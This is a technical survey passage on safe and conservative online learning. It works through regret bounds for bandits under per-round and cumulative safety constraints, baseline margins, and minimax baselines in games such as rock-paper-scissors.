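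The two-instance argument gives a lower bound of the same order. If the dangerous instance has a cost of 1/2 + Δ, the learner can't reliably tell the two instances apart for some fixed multiple of 1/Δ² rounds. In each of these rounds, it must take a precaution of at least Δ/(Δ + ρ) to stay safe. Because Δ is at most ρ, the total precaution is at least of order 1/(Δρ).

The regret from this uncertainty therefore grows as √T/ρ for about 1/Δ² rounds and then stops growing. With ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.05, it levels off at about 200 after 400 rounds, ignoring constant factors. The upper estimate comes from a simplified calculation that assumes the losses are known. A learner that must also learn losses chosen by an opponent still has the ordinary regret of order √T.

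The fixed part of the regret remains. In instances A and B, the learner still needs on the order of 1/(dρ) rounds to find the optimal action, even though that action's cost, 1/2 − ρ, is already strictly inside the constraint.

A positive safety gap is also a strong assumption when the learner may use mixed strategies. If the best safe strategy is strictly inside the constraint, the learner could move a little probability to any other action and stay safe. This means no other action can have a lower total loss, so the strategy would be optimal even without the constraint. When the action with the lowest loss is unsafe, the best strategy plays it as often as the constraint permits, and the gap is zero. Zuo and Stradi note that Amani and colleagues (2019) used a known positive gap to obtain sharper bounds for a different constraint, which requires every action to be safe.

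### Premises and rates

The table omits constants, logarithms and the number of actions. The row on the safety gap assumes known, fixed losses and covers only the part of the regret that replaces √T/ρ.

| Premise | Change | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner does not know d and ρ | It knows both numbers | At least √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), as before | None |
| No violation | Violation may grow, but more slowly than √T | At least √T/ρ | Less than order √T |
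| No violation | COLB and SV-OPS: violation may grow like √T | √T | √T |
| No violation | Safe rounds may offset unsafe ones, and no strictly safe strategy need exist | √T | √T |
| No violation | FlexDOME: near-constant violation, with ρ as an input | T^(5/6), with ρ in the constants | Constant in T |
| Safe from the first round | CV-OPS: no baseline, but a strictly safe policy exists | √T/ρ + 1/ρ⁴ | 1/ρ⁴ |
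| Unknown costs | The learner can compute the safe set before each move | √T | None |
| A poor baseline | The baseline's loss differs from the optimum's by κ, and d = ρ | At least κ√T/ρ + √(ωT) | None |
| The optimum lies on the threshold | The safety gap Δ is positive | 1/(Δρ) for long horizons | None |

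## When every single action must be safe

A learner that only has to keep a strategy's average cost below the threshold may sometimes play an unsafe action if it mixes in enough safe ones. A stricter constraint requires g(aₜ) ≤ α in every round t, where aₜ is the action played in that round. The learner can then never play the risky action from the first example of a mixed strategy, which it could previously play half the time. The comparator is now the best fixed safe action.

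The constraint still applies to an action's average cost, so noise can push the cost of a single round above the limit. Researchers disagree about whether such a constraint should be absolute, even for the same application. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, consider trials of mixed treatments and argue that it is unethical to prescribe a mixture that may harm the patient. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, reply that in drug trials a patient's health responds continuously to the dose, so exceeding the limit by a tiny amount has practically no effect. They add that noise causes some harmful side effects even when the average is within the limit.

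### An action that the learner can never try

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and there are two unrelated actions. The baseline has loss 1 and a known average cost of 0.1. The other action has loss 0, and its average cost is 0.4 in the harmless instance and 0.6 in the dangerous one.

In the dangerous instance, an always-safe learner has probability at most δ of ever playing the second action. Until it plays that action, it observes only baseline costs, which have the same distribution in both instances. Its probability of ever playing the second action is therefore also at most δ in the harmless instance. With probability at least 1 − δ in that instance, it plays the baseline in all T rounds and has regret T.

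The large baseline margin of 0.4 doesn't help. If only the average had to be safe, the same margin would let the learner play the untested action in 4/9 of the rounds from the start.

Learning becomes possible if the learner can infer something about the other actions from the cost of a safe one. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, by Sridharan and Yoo, gives a condition for finitely many actions: any two cost functions that the learner considers possible must differ by at least some fixed amount on an action that is safe from the start. In the example, this would hold if the baseline cost 0.10 whenever the second action was safe and 0.15 whenever it was not. The learner could then find out whether the second action was safe by playing only the baseline.

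### Small steps from a safe action

Linear structure connects the actions more naturally. Let each action be a vector x of n numbers, such as the doses of n drugs, and let its average cost be f·x for an unknown vector f. We place the baseline at the origin and measure costs relative to it, so the baseline has cost 0 and the threshold equals the baseline margin d. If f has length at most 1, every action within distance d of the origin is safe.

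Costs along a line from the origin are proportional to distance, so the learner can estimate the cost of a distant action by playing a nearby one. Suppose d = 0.1 and each observed cost has a standard deviation of 0.5. After 10,000 plays at distance 0.1, the average has a standard error of 0.005. Multiplying the average by ten estimates the cost at distance 1, with a standard error of 0.05. A learner allowed to play at distance 1 would need only 100 observations for the same accuracy. In general, starting with steps of length d multiplies the number of observations needed by 1/d², though the learner can take longer steps as it establishes that they are safe.

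This works only if the intermediate actions exist. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) explicitly assumes this. The assumption is called star convexity, and it roughly means that the learner can move in a straight line from the known safe action to any other. As with mixed strategies, the method also needs a positive margin, because the learner can learn nothing about f from the cost of the origin alone.

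### Safe-LUCB and the safety gap

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) introduced Safe-LUCB, an early two-phase algorithm for this problem. An action x has average loss μ·x and cost μ·Bx, where the matrix B is known and the vector μ is not. The learner observes only noisy losses and must infer the costs from them. The set of actions is convex and contains the origin in its interior.

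1. For T′ rounds, play random actions from the small region around the origin that is safe for every μ the learner considers possible. This produces information about μ in every direction.
2. In each later round, estimate μ by least squares and form a confidence set that contains it with high probability. Among the actions that are safe for every vector in this set, play the one with the lowest optimistic loss.

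An ordinary optimistic algorithm can always choose the optimal action x*, and its analysis depends on this. Safe-LUCB may have to exclude x* because it can't yet prove that x* is safe. Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the regret of safety. Safe-LUCB's first phase is meant to limit this loss, and in one of their simulations, regret grew much faster without it.

The length of the first phase depends on the safety gap Δ, the distance between the cost of x* and the threshold. If Δ is positive, the learner can include x* once its error in estimating the cost of x* is below Δ. With starting steps of order d, the error after T′ rounds is of order 1/(d√T′), so about 1/(d²Δ²) rounds are enough, ignoring the dimension and a logarithm. After that, the algorithm behaves like an unconstrained one, and its total regret is of order √T up to logarithms. But the learner needs Δ, or a positive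 lower bound on it, to decide when to stop exploring. Amani and colleagues also propose a variant that estimates Δ as it explores. It did better in simulations with a positive gap, but they give no separate regret analysis for it.

As with mixed strategies, a positive gap means that x* would be optimal even without the safety constraint. The √T bound therefore covers only cases where the constraint makes the optimal action harder to find but doesn't change which action is optimal.

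When Δ is zero or unknown, the learner chooses T′ by balancing two sources of regret. Exploration adds regret of at most order T′. Afterwards, the learner stays short of x* by about 1/√T′ in each round, which adds about T/√T′ in total, ignoring the margin, constants and logarithms. For a million rounds, the trade-off is as follows.

| Exploration rounds T′ | Later shortfall T/√T′ | Sum |
|---|---|---|
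| 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

The two losses are equal at T′ = T^(2/3), and the general regret bound for Safe-LUCB is of this order. For T = 1,000,000, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while the √T rate for a known positive gap gives 1,000. A small margin d lengthens the exploration further, and the bound with d included is T^(2/3)/d^(4/3).

### When the constraint is on the reward

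Khezeli and Bitar obtain a regret bound of order √T log T without mentioning a safety gap. In their problem, the learner maximises a linear reward, and the expected reward of every action it plays must be at least a threshold b. The learner starts with a baseline action whose expected reward is known to be at least b₀, where b₀ > b. They call b₀ − b an exploration budget, and it is another form of the baseline margin d.

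Their algorithm explores by playing a point a fraction of the way from a safe action to a random action on the edge of the set. The largest allowed fraction is proportional to d. In their simulation, the actions form a disc of radius 1, the baseline reward is 2.24 and the threshold is 80 per cent of that, so the margin is 0.448 and the learner can go up to 22.4 per cent of the way. This resembles the mixing rule, but the learner plays the intermediate point instead of choosing at random between the two actions. When the learner has enough information and can show that the action with the highest estimated reward is safe, it plays that action instead.

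The rate is faster for two reasons. First, the reward that the learner maximises is also the quantity that must not fall too low. The best action is at least as good as the baseline, so its safety gap is at least d, and the learner knows this from the start. Second, the set of actions is an ellipsoid. Near the best point on its curved boundary, a small error in position causes a loss proportional to the square of that error, so about √T exploratory rounds are enough.

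The constant in this bound depends on the margin. Each exploratory play yields information proportional to d², so reaching the required amount can take on the order of √T/d² such plays if the algorithm's other settings stay fixed. Amani and colleagues solve a harder problem, because their constraint can make the best action unsafe.

### Caution has to yield information

To cover both linear and non-linear constraints, Sridharan and Yoo measure how much loss a safe choice adds relative to how much the learner can learn from it. An opponent may choose the losses, and after each round the learner sees the whole loss function and a noisy value of the constraint function for the action it played. The learner keeps a list of functions that could be the true constraint and removes those that the data contradict.

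At any time, some actions are safe under at least one remaining function and others are safe under all of them. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes a choice from the first, optimistic set. A mapping M then replaces it with a choice from the second, pessimistic set, which is what the learner plays. Let the width of an action be the largest disagreement among the remaining functions about its cost. For a number κ > 0, the complexity measure is

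V(κ) = (largest possible extra loss from replacing the proposal) − κ × (expected width of the action played).

If V(κ) is zero or negative, the extra loss is at most κ times the width. Large widths can't persist, because playing an action with a large width gives the learner evidence against some of the remaining functions. The eluder dimension limits how often this can happen. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's cost can still be uncertain after the learner has nearly settled the costs of all the earlier ones. For linear costs in n dimensions, the widths over T rounds sum to order n√T, up to logarithmic factors. The regret is then at most κ times this sum, plus the regret of the ordinary learning algorithm and a term of order √T to account for randomness.

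In the example with two unrelated actions, the learner has to replace the proposed zero-loss action with the baseline, so the extra loss is 1. The baseline's cost is known, so its width is 0 and V(κ) = 1 in every round, however large κ is.

The accompanying lower bound generalises this case. It assumes one fixed loss function, normally distributed noise and a finite eluder dimension at every scale. If there is some κ for which the long-run average of V(κ) stays above zero whichever mapping the learner uses, then no always-safe algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T. The proof uses a set of safe actions whose costs the learner can eventually determine as precisely as it likes, without ever being able to certify an action outside the set. As before, the learner is confined to this set and loses at least a fixed amount in every round.

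This lower bound concerns whether learning is possible at all. It separates problems with linear regret from the rest, but it gives no rate for a finite horizon and doesn't show how regret depends on the margin d. We therefore can't use it to tell whether regret grows as √T or T^(2/3), or as 1/d or 1/d².

### Scaling back towards the origin

For linear constraints, a simple mapping keeps V(κ) at or below zero. If the proposed action z isn't provably safe, the learner plays γz instead, where γ is the largest fraction for which γz is provably safe.

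Suppose γ is less than 1. Then γz lies on the edge of the pessimistic set, so at least one remaining cost function gives it a cost of exactly d. The proposal z was in the optimistic set, so some remaining function gives z a cost of at most d, and γz a cost of at most γd. The width of γz is therefore at least

d − γd = (1 − γ)d.

If actions have length at most 1 and the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, replacing z with γz adds at most 1 − γ to the loss. The extra loss is therefore at most 1/d times the width, so κ = 1/d is enough.

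For example, let d = 0.1 and let the possible costs of z range from 0.10 to 0.25. The learner plays 0.4z, whose cost lies between 0.04 and 0.10, a range of width 0.06. This adds at most 0.6 to the loss. As the uncertainty about z shrinks, γ rises and the extra loss falls.

With linear losses, the regret bound is of order (n/d)√T, up to a logarithmic factor, and holds without a safety gap. If there are m constraints and the learner observes each cost separately, the bound grows by a factor of m. The proof gets from width to loss by essentially the same step that removed a factor of 1/d from the analysis of S-OPS, with the origin as the baseline.

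### Whether the slower rates were artefacts

According to Sridharan and Yoo, the best previous bound for their setting was T^(2/3), from an algorithm by Chaudhary and Kalathil (2022) that explores first and then exploits. The √T bound shows that the slower rate came from separating the two phases. This conclusion requires linear losses and constraints, a convex and bounded set of actions, a known safe region of radius d, losses revealed in full, and a noisy observation of the cost itself.

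The scaling argument fails in the Safe-LUCB setting, where the learner doesn't observe the cost. Playing part of the way towards x gives information about the loss μ·x, but safety depends on μ·Bx, and Bx may point in an entirely different direction. Amani and colleagues left open whether their T^(2/3) rate could be improved. A small example, not in their paper, shows that in general it can't.

Each action is a point (x₁, x₂) in the unit disc with x₂ ≥ x₁ − 1/2. Its loss is −x₁/2 + vx₂ and its cost is vx₁, with a safety threshold of 1/8 on the cost. The learner doesn't know v, which is 1/4 in the harmless instance and 1/4 + ε in the dangerous one. It observes losses with normal noise of variance 1.

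1. In the harmless instance, the best safe action is (1/2, 0). Any other safe action adds at least |x₂|/4 to the regret.
2. The learner sees v only through vx₂, so the optimal action reveals nothing about it. One play adds ε²x₂²/2 to the relative entropy between the instances. Since |x₂| is at most 1, this is at most 2ε² times the regret of that play.
3. If the expected regret is below 1/(16ε²), the total relative entropy is therefore below 1/8. By Pinsker's inequality, with probability at least 3/4 − δ the learner then takes the precautions that the dangerous instance requires.
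4. For ε up to 1/4, those precautions keep x₁ at least ε below 1/2, which adds at least ε/4 to the regret in every round.

If δ is negligible, setting ε = T^(−1/3) gives regret of order T^(2/3) in either case. The slower rate is therefore inherent to the problem only when the learner has to infer costs from losses instead of observing them.

### Lower bounds that contain the margin

Shi and colleagues state an explicit lower bound for Markov decision processes in which every transition must be safe. The learner starts with a part of the environment that it knows to be safe. Here d is the threshold minus the highest cost in that part, with a further deduction for how much the cost can vary with the next state. For K episodes of H steps and n features, the bound is

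max( nH√K/(16√2), H/(24d²) ).

The first term of the lower bound grows with the number of episodes K, but the margin d appears only in the second term, which doesn't grow. So even if we accept the theorem, it doesn't show that the growing part of the regret has to depend on d, as it does in the paper's upper bound for its algorithm, which is of order H³√(n³K)/d.

The proof of the second term has a more serious problem. It uses an action whose cost is d above the threshold in one instance and d below it in the other. According to the proof, the learner must play this action about 1/(4d²) times in the first instance, but the action is unsafe there, so a strictly safe learner must not play it. The argument comes from Pacchiano and colleagues' bound for mixed strategies, which may occasionally play an unsafe action. A strictly safe learner would never try the action, so its regret in the second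 instance would be linear, as with the two unrelated actions. The instances also consist of separate actions with none in between, whereas the algorithm relies on star convexity. The proof therefore does not establish the term H/(24d²) for the problems that the algorithm can solve.

Chen and colleagues give a sounder construction in one dimension. The learner maximises x between 0 and 1 under the constraint ax ≤ 1/4, where the unknown a is either (1 − κ)/2 or (1 + κ)/2. The best safe x is then 1/(2(1 − κ)) or 1/(2(1 + κ)), respectively. For T = 10,000 and κ = 1/√T = 0.01, these points are about 0.505 and 0.495, and the learner can't reliably tell which is right. If it chooses x below their midpoint when the limit is 0.505, it loses at least 0.005 of reward in that round. If it chooses x above the midpoint when the limit is 0.495, ax exceeds 1/4 by at least 0.0025.

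For every algorithm, either the expected regret or the expected total violation is of order at least √T on some instance. An always-safe algorithm has no violation, so its expected regret must be of order at least √T on some instance. Other algorithms can have lower regret if they allow violations. Under a mild condition on the optimum, the same paper's DOSLB algorithm, which is optimistic about both reward and safety, has regret of order log² T and violation of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

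The instances are easy in the usual sense because the other corner points are clearly bad. The point x = 0 earns at least 0.4 less than the optimum, and x = 1 exceeds the threshold by at least 1/8. If the constraint were known, the learner would only have to choose among corners, and its regret would be of order log² T. The √T regret comes from having to locate the boundary.

The threshold in this construction is fixed, but we can rescale it to bring in the margin. Let the threshold be d and let a be 2d(1 − κ) or 2d(1 + κ), which leaves the two best points where they were. With normal noise of variance 1, one observation now adds at most 8d²κ² to the relative entropy. For κ = 1/(8d√T), the total over T rounds is at most 1/8. An always-safe learner has to stay below the lower of the two points in the dangerous instance, and it does the same in the harmless one with probability at least 3/4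 − δ. There it gives up at least κ per round, so the regret is at least

κT = √T/(8d).

For d = 0.1 and T = 10,000, this is 125. The factor 1/d in Sridharan and Yoo's bound is therefore necessary when the starting action is also the safest one, as it is here.

The upper and lower bounds no longer match when another action is much safer than the starting one. A mixed strategy's expected cost is a linear function of its probabilities, so the strategy is a point in a linear problem. Zuo and Stradi's lower bound √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) therefore also applies to a strictly safe learner that chooses such a point and observes a single noisy cost for it. The scaling algorithm always moves back towards its original starting action, and its guarantee remains of order √T/d however large ρ is.

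## Safety measured against a baseline or the value of a game

Some learners can afford a bad round as long as their running total stays close to what a familiar strategy would have earned. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give the example of a company that wants to test new web pages but can never afford to fall more than 10 per cent behind the revenue its current page would have brought in. The baseline is now a single action with a known average reward r₀, and there are K new actions whose average rewards lie somewhere between 0 and 1. After every round t, the actions played so far must satisfy

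total average reward ≥ (1 − f) r₀ t,

where f is the allowed fraction, 0.1 for the company. The learner sees a noisy reward for the action it plays, and its regret is the shortfall from always playing the best single action.

### An allowance that the learner can save

Each round of baseline play yields fr₀ more reward than the constraint requires. The learner can accumulate this surplus and use it to explore later. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) applies the constraint to the rewards actually received and assumes that the baseline always gives a reward of exactly r₀. Its rule permits a new action whenever the accumulated surplus would stay at or above zero even if that action gave no reward.

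With r₀ = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the constraint requires 0.45 per round. The ledger below follows one permitted schedule and assumes, for simplicity, that each action always yields its average reward.

| Rounds | Action | Reward per round | Change in balance per round | Balance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–90 | Baseline | 0.50 | +0.05 | 4.50 |
| 91–100 | New action A | 0.40 | −0.05 | 4.00 |
| 101–110 | New action B | 0.10 | −0.35 | 0.50 |
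| 111–200 | New action C | 0.60 | +0.15 | 14.00 |

A per-round constraint would forbid the play in rounds 91 to 110, because an earlier surplus would not count. If it applied to the average of a mixed strategy, the learner could at first give an untested action a probability of at most 1/10, however long it had played the baseline. Under the cumulative constraint, the learner can play such an action ten times in a row.

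Action C also builds the balance three times as fast as the baseline does. As in the problem Khezeli and Bitar studied, the learner maximises the same quantity that the constraint protects, so finding a better action loosens the constraint.

### The lower bound for conservative bandits

Wu and colleagues prove their lower bound for rewards with normal noise of variance 1. Fix r₀, f and the horizon T, and assume that r₀ and 1 − r₀ are both at least

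max( 1/(2√f), √(e + 1/2) ) · √(K/T).

Take any algorithm whose expected total reward is at least (1 − f)r₀T whatever the average rewards of the new actions are. Then for some choice of those averages, its expected regret is at least

max( K/((16e + 8)fr₀), √(KT)/√(16e + 8) ).

Here e ≈ 2.718, so 16e + 8 is about 51.5. The theorem holds even if the algorithm knows r₀. It uses only the total at the end of the game, so it also covers learners that fall too far behind during the game but catch up by the end.

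The second term reflects the ordinary difficulty of a bandit problem. If K = 4, r₀ = 0.5, f = 0.001 and T = 10,000, the learner may finish no more than fr₀T = 5 units behind the baseline, and the first term gives a regret of at least 155, compared with 28 from the second. The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that some algorithm always has regret below 155.

1. In the first instance, all four new actions earn 0.3, so the baseline is the best action. Each play of a new action loses 0.2. The constraint limits the expected loss to 5, so the learner plays new actions at most 25 times on average.
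2. In a second instance, one of the four earns 0.7 instead. Every play of anything else now loses at least 0.2, so an algorithm with regret below 155 plays the good action in all but about 780 rounds on average.
3. Consider the event that the learner plays this action at most 50 times. It has probability at least 1/2 in the first instance and less than 1/(4e), or about 0.09, in the second. The records of play can differ this much only if their relative entropy is at least 1/2.
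4. One play of the action contributes 0.08, so the learner must play it more than 6.25 times on average in the first instance. The same holds for the other three new actions. That makes more than 25 plays, with a loss of more than 5, which the constraint rules out.

The gap of 0.2 comes from the formula K/(4fr₀T), which makes the necessary exploration just too expensive for the allowance.

With the constants as proved, the first term is larger than the ordinary term only if T is below K/(51.5f²r₀²). The theorem also assumes that T is at least K/(4fr₀²). Both conditions can hold only when f is below about 0.078. The company's f is 10 per cent, or 0.1, so the ordinary term is larger whenever the theorem applies.

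### Why the margin adds to the regret

Here fr₀ corresponds to the baseline margin d, since it is the slack that one round of baseline play provides. In the per-round problem, a margin multiplied √T, whereas K/(fr₀) is a separate regret term that does not grow with the horizon. An algorithm can achieve this up to logarithmic factors.

BudgetFirst, a naive algorithm that Wu and colleagues use for comparison, does worse because it plays the baseline until it has saved enough to cover all the losses an ordinary bandit algorithm might incur over the whole game. Those losses are of order √(KT), so this takes about √(KT)/(fr₀) rounds. Suppose K = 4, r₀ = 0.5, f = 0.1 and the best new action earns 0.6. Ignoring constants and logarithms, BudgetFirst plays the baseline for 4,000 rounds when T is 10,000, and for 40,000 when T is a million. Each of these rounds adds 0.1 to the regret.

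In each round, their main algorithm, Conservative UCB, finds the action with the highest plausible average reward and makes a cautious estimate of the balance after playing it. If the estimate is not negative, the algorithm plays that action to explore. Otherwise, it plays the baseline to build up the balance.

To see why this is so much cheaper, let κ be the amount by which the baseline falls short of the best action. After m plays of new actions, a good learner has lost about √(Km) relative to the best action. But the best action earns κ more per round than the baseline, so relative to the baseline the learner is behind by only about

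√(Km) − κm.

The learner is never more than K/(4κ) behind, and it reaches this maximum after K/(4κ²) plays. In the example, κ is 0.1, so the learner is at most about 10 units behind, after 100 plays. Covering 10 units takes 200 rounds of baseline play, which add 20 to the regret. In general, the added regret is K/(4κ) × 1/(fr₀) × κ = K/(4fr₀), which contains neither κ nor T.

Under a cumulative constraint, the gains from exploration eventually make up for its losses, and the learner no longer has to track the balance between them. This point never comes under a per-round constraint, so the learner has to keep taking precautions until the last round.

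The regret added by the safety constraint can still grow with the horizon T if f shrinks as T increases. If f = T^(−a) for some a between 0 and 1, the added regret is of order T^a in the worst case. It is much lower when the baseline is nearly optimal and most of the new actions are clearly bad, because the learner then discards those actions quickly and loses little while playing the baseline to build up room for exploration.

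If an opponent chooses the rewards of the new actions, the bound of Wu and colleagues rises to order K/(fr₀)², again ignoring logarithms. The good rewards may come late, so the learner can't rely on the gain κm. It has to wait until its allowance fr₀t exceeds possible losses of order √(Kt), which takes K/(fr₀)² rounds, or 1,600 in the example. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could avoid the square on fr₀.

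### Other problems by reduction

The calculation with κ also works in reverse, as a way of turning lower bounds for unconstrained learners into lower bounds for conservative ones. Suppose that in some class of bandit problems, every learner's first m plays of new actions have total regret at least r(m) on some instance. Choose a baseline that is worse than the best action by r(m)/(2m) per round. Those m plays then leave the learner at least r(m)/2 behind the baseline, so it can't complete them before round r(m)/(2fr₀). By that time its regret is at least

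r(m)/(2m) × r(m)/(2fr₀) = r(m)²/(4mfr₀).

For ordinary bandits, r(m) is of order √(Km), which again gives K/(fr₀). For linear bandits with n features, r(m) is of order n√m, which gives n²/(fr₀). This argument is only a sketch, and it assumes the game is long enough for the learner to complete the m plays.

Du and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same order for linear bandits, up to logarithms. Their result is itself a reduction that converts any standard bandit algorithm with regret B(T) into a conservative one with regret at most B(T) + Cκ, where C depends on the problem but not on T. The proof applies a concentration inequality at a random time as if that time were fixed, but a bound that holds for all rounds at once should repair this step. Garcelon and colleagues extended conservative exploration to Markov decision processes in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*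 (2020), with regret of order √T.

### Favouring one action over the others

The conservative constraint limits the regret relative to one particular action, the baseline, to fr₀T by the end of the game. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, asks what such a preference costs in general. Let Rᵢ be the largest expected regret relative to action i that an algorithm can have on any instance. The Pareto regret frontier is the set of combinations (R₁, …, R_K) in which no entry can be lowered without raising another. Up to constant factors, and as long as no entry exceeds T, every algorithm must satisfy

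Rᵢ ≥ Σ T/Rⱼ, summed over all actions j other than i,

and for any combination that satisfies these inequalities there is an algorithm that achieves it. It follows that regret of at most B relative to one action forces regret of order KT/B relative to another.

The bound holds because the learner must tell similar instances apart. If action j is better than the favoured action by slightly more than Rⱼ/T per round, the learner has to detect this, or its regret relative to j will exceed Rⱼ. Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² plays of action j. If j is instead worse by ε, these plays lose about 1/ε in total, which is about T/Rⱼ when ε is about Rⱼ/T. The learner incurs this loss for every action it might switch to.

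For two actions and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the trade-off is as follows.

| Regret relative to the favoured action | Regret relative to the other action |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 |

Setting B = fr₀T gives the term K/(fr₀) in the conservative lower bound. Wu and colleagues note that their theorem almost follows from Lattimore's, except that his learner does not know r₀.

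The last row means that a learner with constant regret relative to a single action can't learn anything useful about the alternatives. This follows from bandit feedback. If the learner saw the rewards of all actions after every round, it could keep playing the favoured action while gathering evidence about the rest. Lattimore points out that constant regret relative to one action would then add very little to the regret relative to the others.

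### The minimax strategy as a baseline

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain. A minimax strategy minimises the player's expected loss against the worst possible opponent, and this minimum is the value of the game. If the players could swap roles without changing the game, the game is symmetric and its value is zero.

In rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1, the minimax strategy plays each action with probability 1/3. It neither gains nor loses in expectation against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. A standard learning algorithm would soon learn to play paper against that opponent and win almost every round afterward, but it could lose on the order of √T against a competent opponent while learning.

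A cautious player wants an absolute limit on its losses, so an allowance of 10 per cent of the minimax strategy's earnings doesn't suit this problem. The allowance is zero when that strategy earns zero, but if we shift the payoffs so that it earns 0.5 per round, the learner can end up 500 units behind after 10,000 rounds.

In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for bandit feedback whose expected regret is at most 1 relative to a baseline strategy and at most order √T/q, up to logarithmic factors, relative to the best fixed strategy. Here T is the number of rounds and q is the smallest probability that the baseline gives to any action, which must be positive. The bounds hold for losses between 0 and 1, even if an opponent chooses them.

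This is consistent with Lattimore's result, which concerns a baseline that always plays one action. When the baseline sometimes plays every action, a player explores just by following it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who follows the minimax strategy sees the result of each action in about a third of the rounds without taking extra risk.

### How the learner pays for its risks

The algorithm always plays a mixture of the baseline and an ordinary learning strategy. It starts with almost all the weight on the baseline and doubles the weight on the learning strategy from one phase to the next. The starting weight is 1/R, where

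R = √(2T ln K)/q

is a limit on the regret of the learning strategy within a phase. For rock-paper-scissors over 10,000 rounds R is about 445, which the analysis rounds up to 512, the next power of two.

A phase ends when the baseline's estimated loss since the start of the phase exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by more than 2R. At that point the learning strategy is at most R behind the best fixed strategy, so it is at least R ahead of the baseline. The learner has put only a small weight on the learning strategy, so the learner gains only a proportional share of this lead. The learning strategy then restarts with twice the weight.

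| Phase | Weight on the learning strategy | Most that the phase can lose relative to the baseline | Least that it has gained if it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/512 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/256 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/128 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/64 | 8 | 8 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 1 | 512 | – |

A learner that reaches phase 4 has gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. If it then loses 8, it is at most 1 behind the baseline, and the same limit holds in every other phase. As in the conservative setting, earlier gains allow the learner to take later risks, but here it starts with an allowance of only 1 and the baseline adds nothing to it.

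The table tracks estimated losses, which are correct on average, so the guarantee applies to the expected loss. On the original scale, where the payoffs are −1, 0 and 1, a regret of 1 corresponds to two stakes. Luck has a far larger effect, since even playing only the minimax strategy for 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors gives a total payoff with a standard deviation of about 82 stakes.

The learner is also slow to exploit a weak opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, the baseline loses 0.5 more per round than paper on the 0-to-1 scale, so each phase lasts about 2,048 rounds. After 10,000 rounds the learner is still in phase 5 with a weight of 1/32, and it has won at most about 117 of the 10,000 stakes that paper would have won. In a game of a million rounds, R is rounded up to 8,192, so the learner needs thirteen phases of about 33,000 rounds each, or 426,000 rounds, before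 it plays the learning strategy with full weight. It wins nearly all of the remaining 574,000 rounds.

Müller and colleagues also used Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards, to test a version for games with several moves. In games of 1,000 rounds, this version stayed close to minimax play at first and then began to exploit weak opponents. It did not lose money to the minimax strategy or to an ordinary learning algorithm. The researchers repeated each experiment only five times.

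The exploitation guarantee compares the learner with the best fixed strategy against the moves the opponent actually made. An opponent who notices that it is losing may switch to minimax play, leaving nothing to exploit. Low regret therefore means a large gain only if the opponent keeps making mistakes.

### How the least probability enters

Many games have minimax strategies that never use some of the actions. The learner can then run the same algorithm on only the actions that the strategy uses. Its expected loss relative to minimax play is still at most a constant, but it can exploit the opponent only with those actions, so it never discovers a weakness that only an excluded action could exploit.

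When q is positive but small, the baseline explores the rarest action only about qT times. Müller and colleagues prove that any algorithm with constant regret relative to a certain baseline of this kind has worst-case regret of at least order

√(T/q) − T^(1/4)/q^(3/4).

The second term is small compared with the first when T is much larger than 1/q. The proof uses two actions and a baseline that plays action 2 with probability q. The average loss is 1/2 for action 1, and for action 2 it is 1/2 + ε in one instance and 1/2 − ε in the other.

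1. In the first instance, every play of action 2 beyond the baseline's own qT adds ε to the regret relative to the baseline. If this regret is at most 1, the learner makes at most qT + 1/ε plays of action 2 on average.
2. Each of these plays contributes about 8ε² to the relative entropy. With ε a small multiple of 1/√(qT), the total stays small, so the learner can't reliably tell the instances apart.
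3. In the second instance it therefore also plays action 2 in only a small share of the rounds, although that action is now the best. It loses about ε in each of the others, which adds up to order εT, or √(T/q).

(The published proof understates the relative entropy by a constant factor, which changes the constants in the bound but not its order.)

For T = 1,000,000 and q = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the lower bound is about 10,000 and the upper bound √T/q is 100,000. An unconstrained learner would have regret of about 1,000.

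If the losses come from fixed distributions, Müller and colleagues match the lower bound for long games with a simpler algorithm. It starts with the baseline and moves probability from one action to another only when the data show that the second is better. With high probability, each strategy is then at least as good as the one before it, so the learner is never worse than the baseline in any round. The learner thus meets a hard per-round constraint with a baseline margin of zero, the case in which an always-safe learner could not explore at all. It can explore here because the baseline itself plays every action. The algorithm's regret is of order √(T/q) + 1/q², up to logarithmic factors.

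In games with several moves, such as poker, q is the smallest product of the player's own probabilities along any path of play. It falls quickly as the game gets longer. A player who chooses between two options with equal probability ten times in a row has q = 1/1,024. Müller and colleagues extend their lower bound to games of any length by reduction, using a game that contains the single-move problem. Their upper bound is of order √(XH³T)/q for a game with H stages and X situations that the player can distinguish.

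### A logarithmic guarantee without a fixed horizon

The algorithm of Müller and colleagues has to know T in advance. In October 2026, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis removed this requirement in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* with an algorithm called DUET. Its guarantee is slightly weaker, because its expected regret relative to the baseline is logarithmic in T instead of constant. For rock-paper-scissors over a million rounds, DUET's bound is 52 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 1 for the algorithm of Müller and colleagues.

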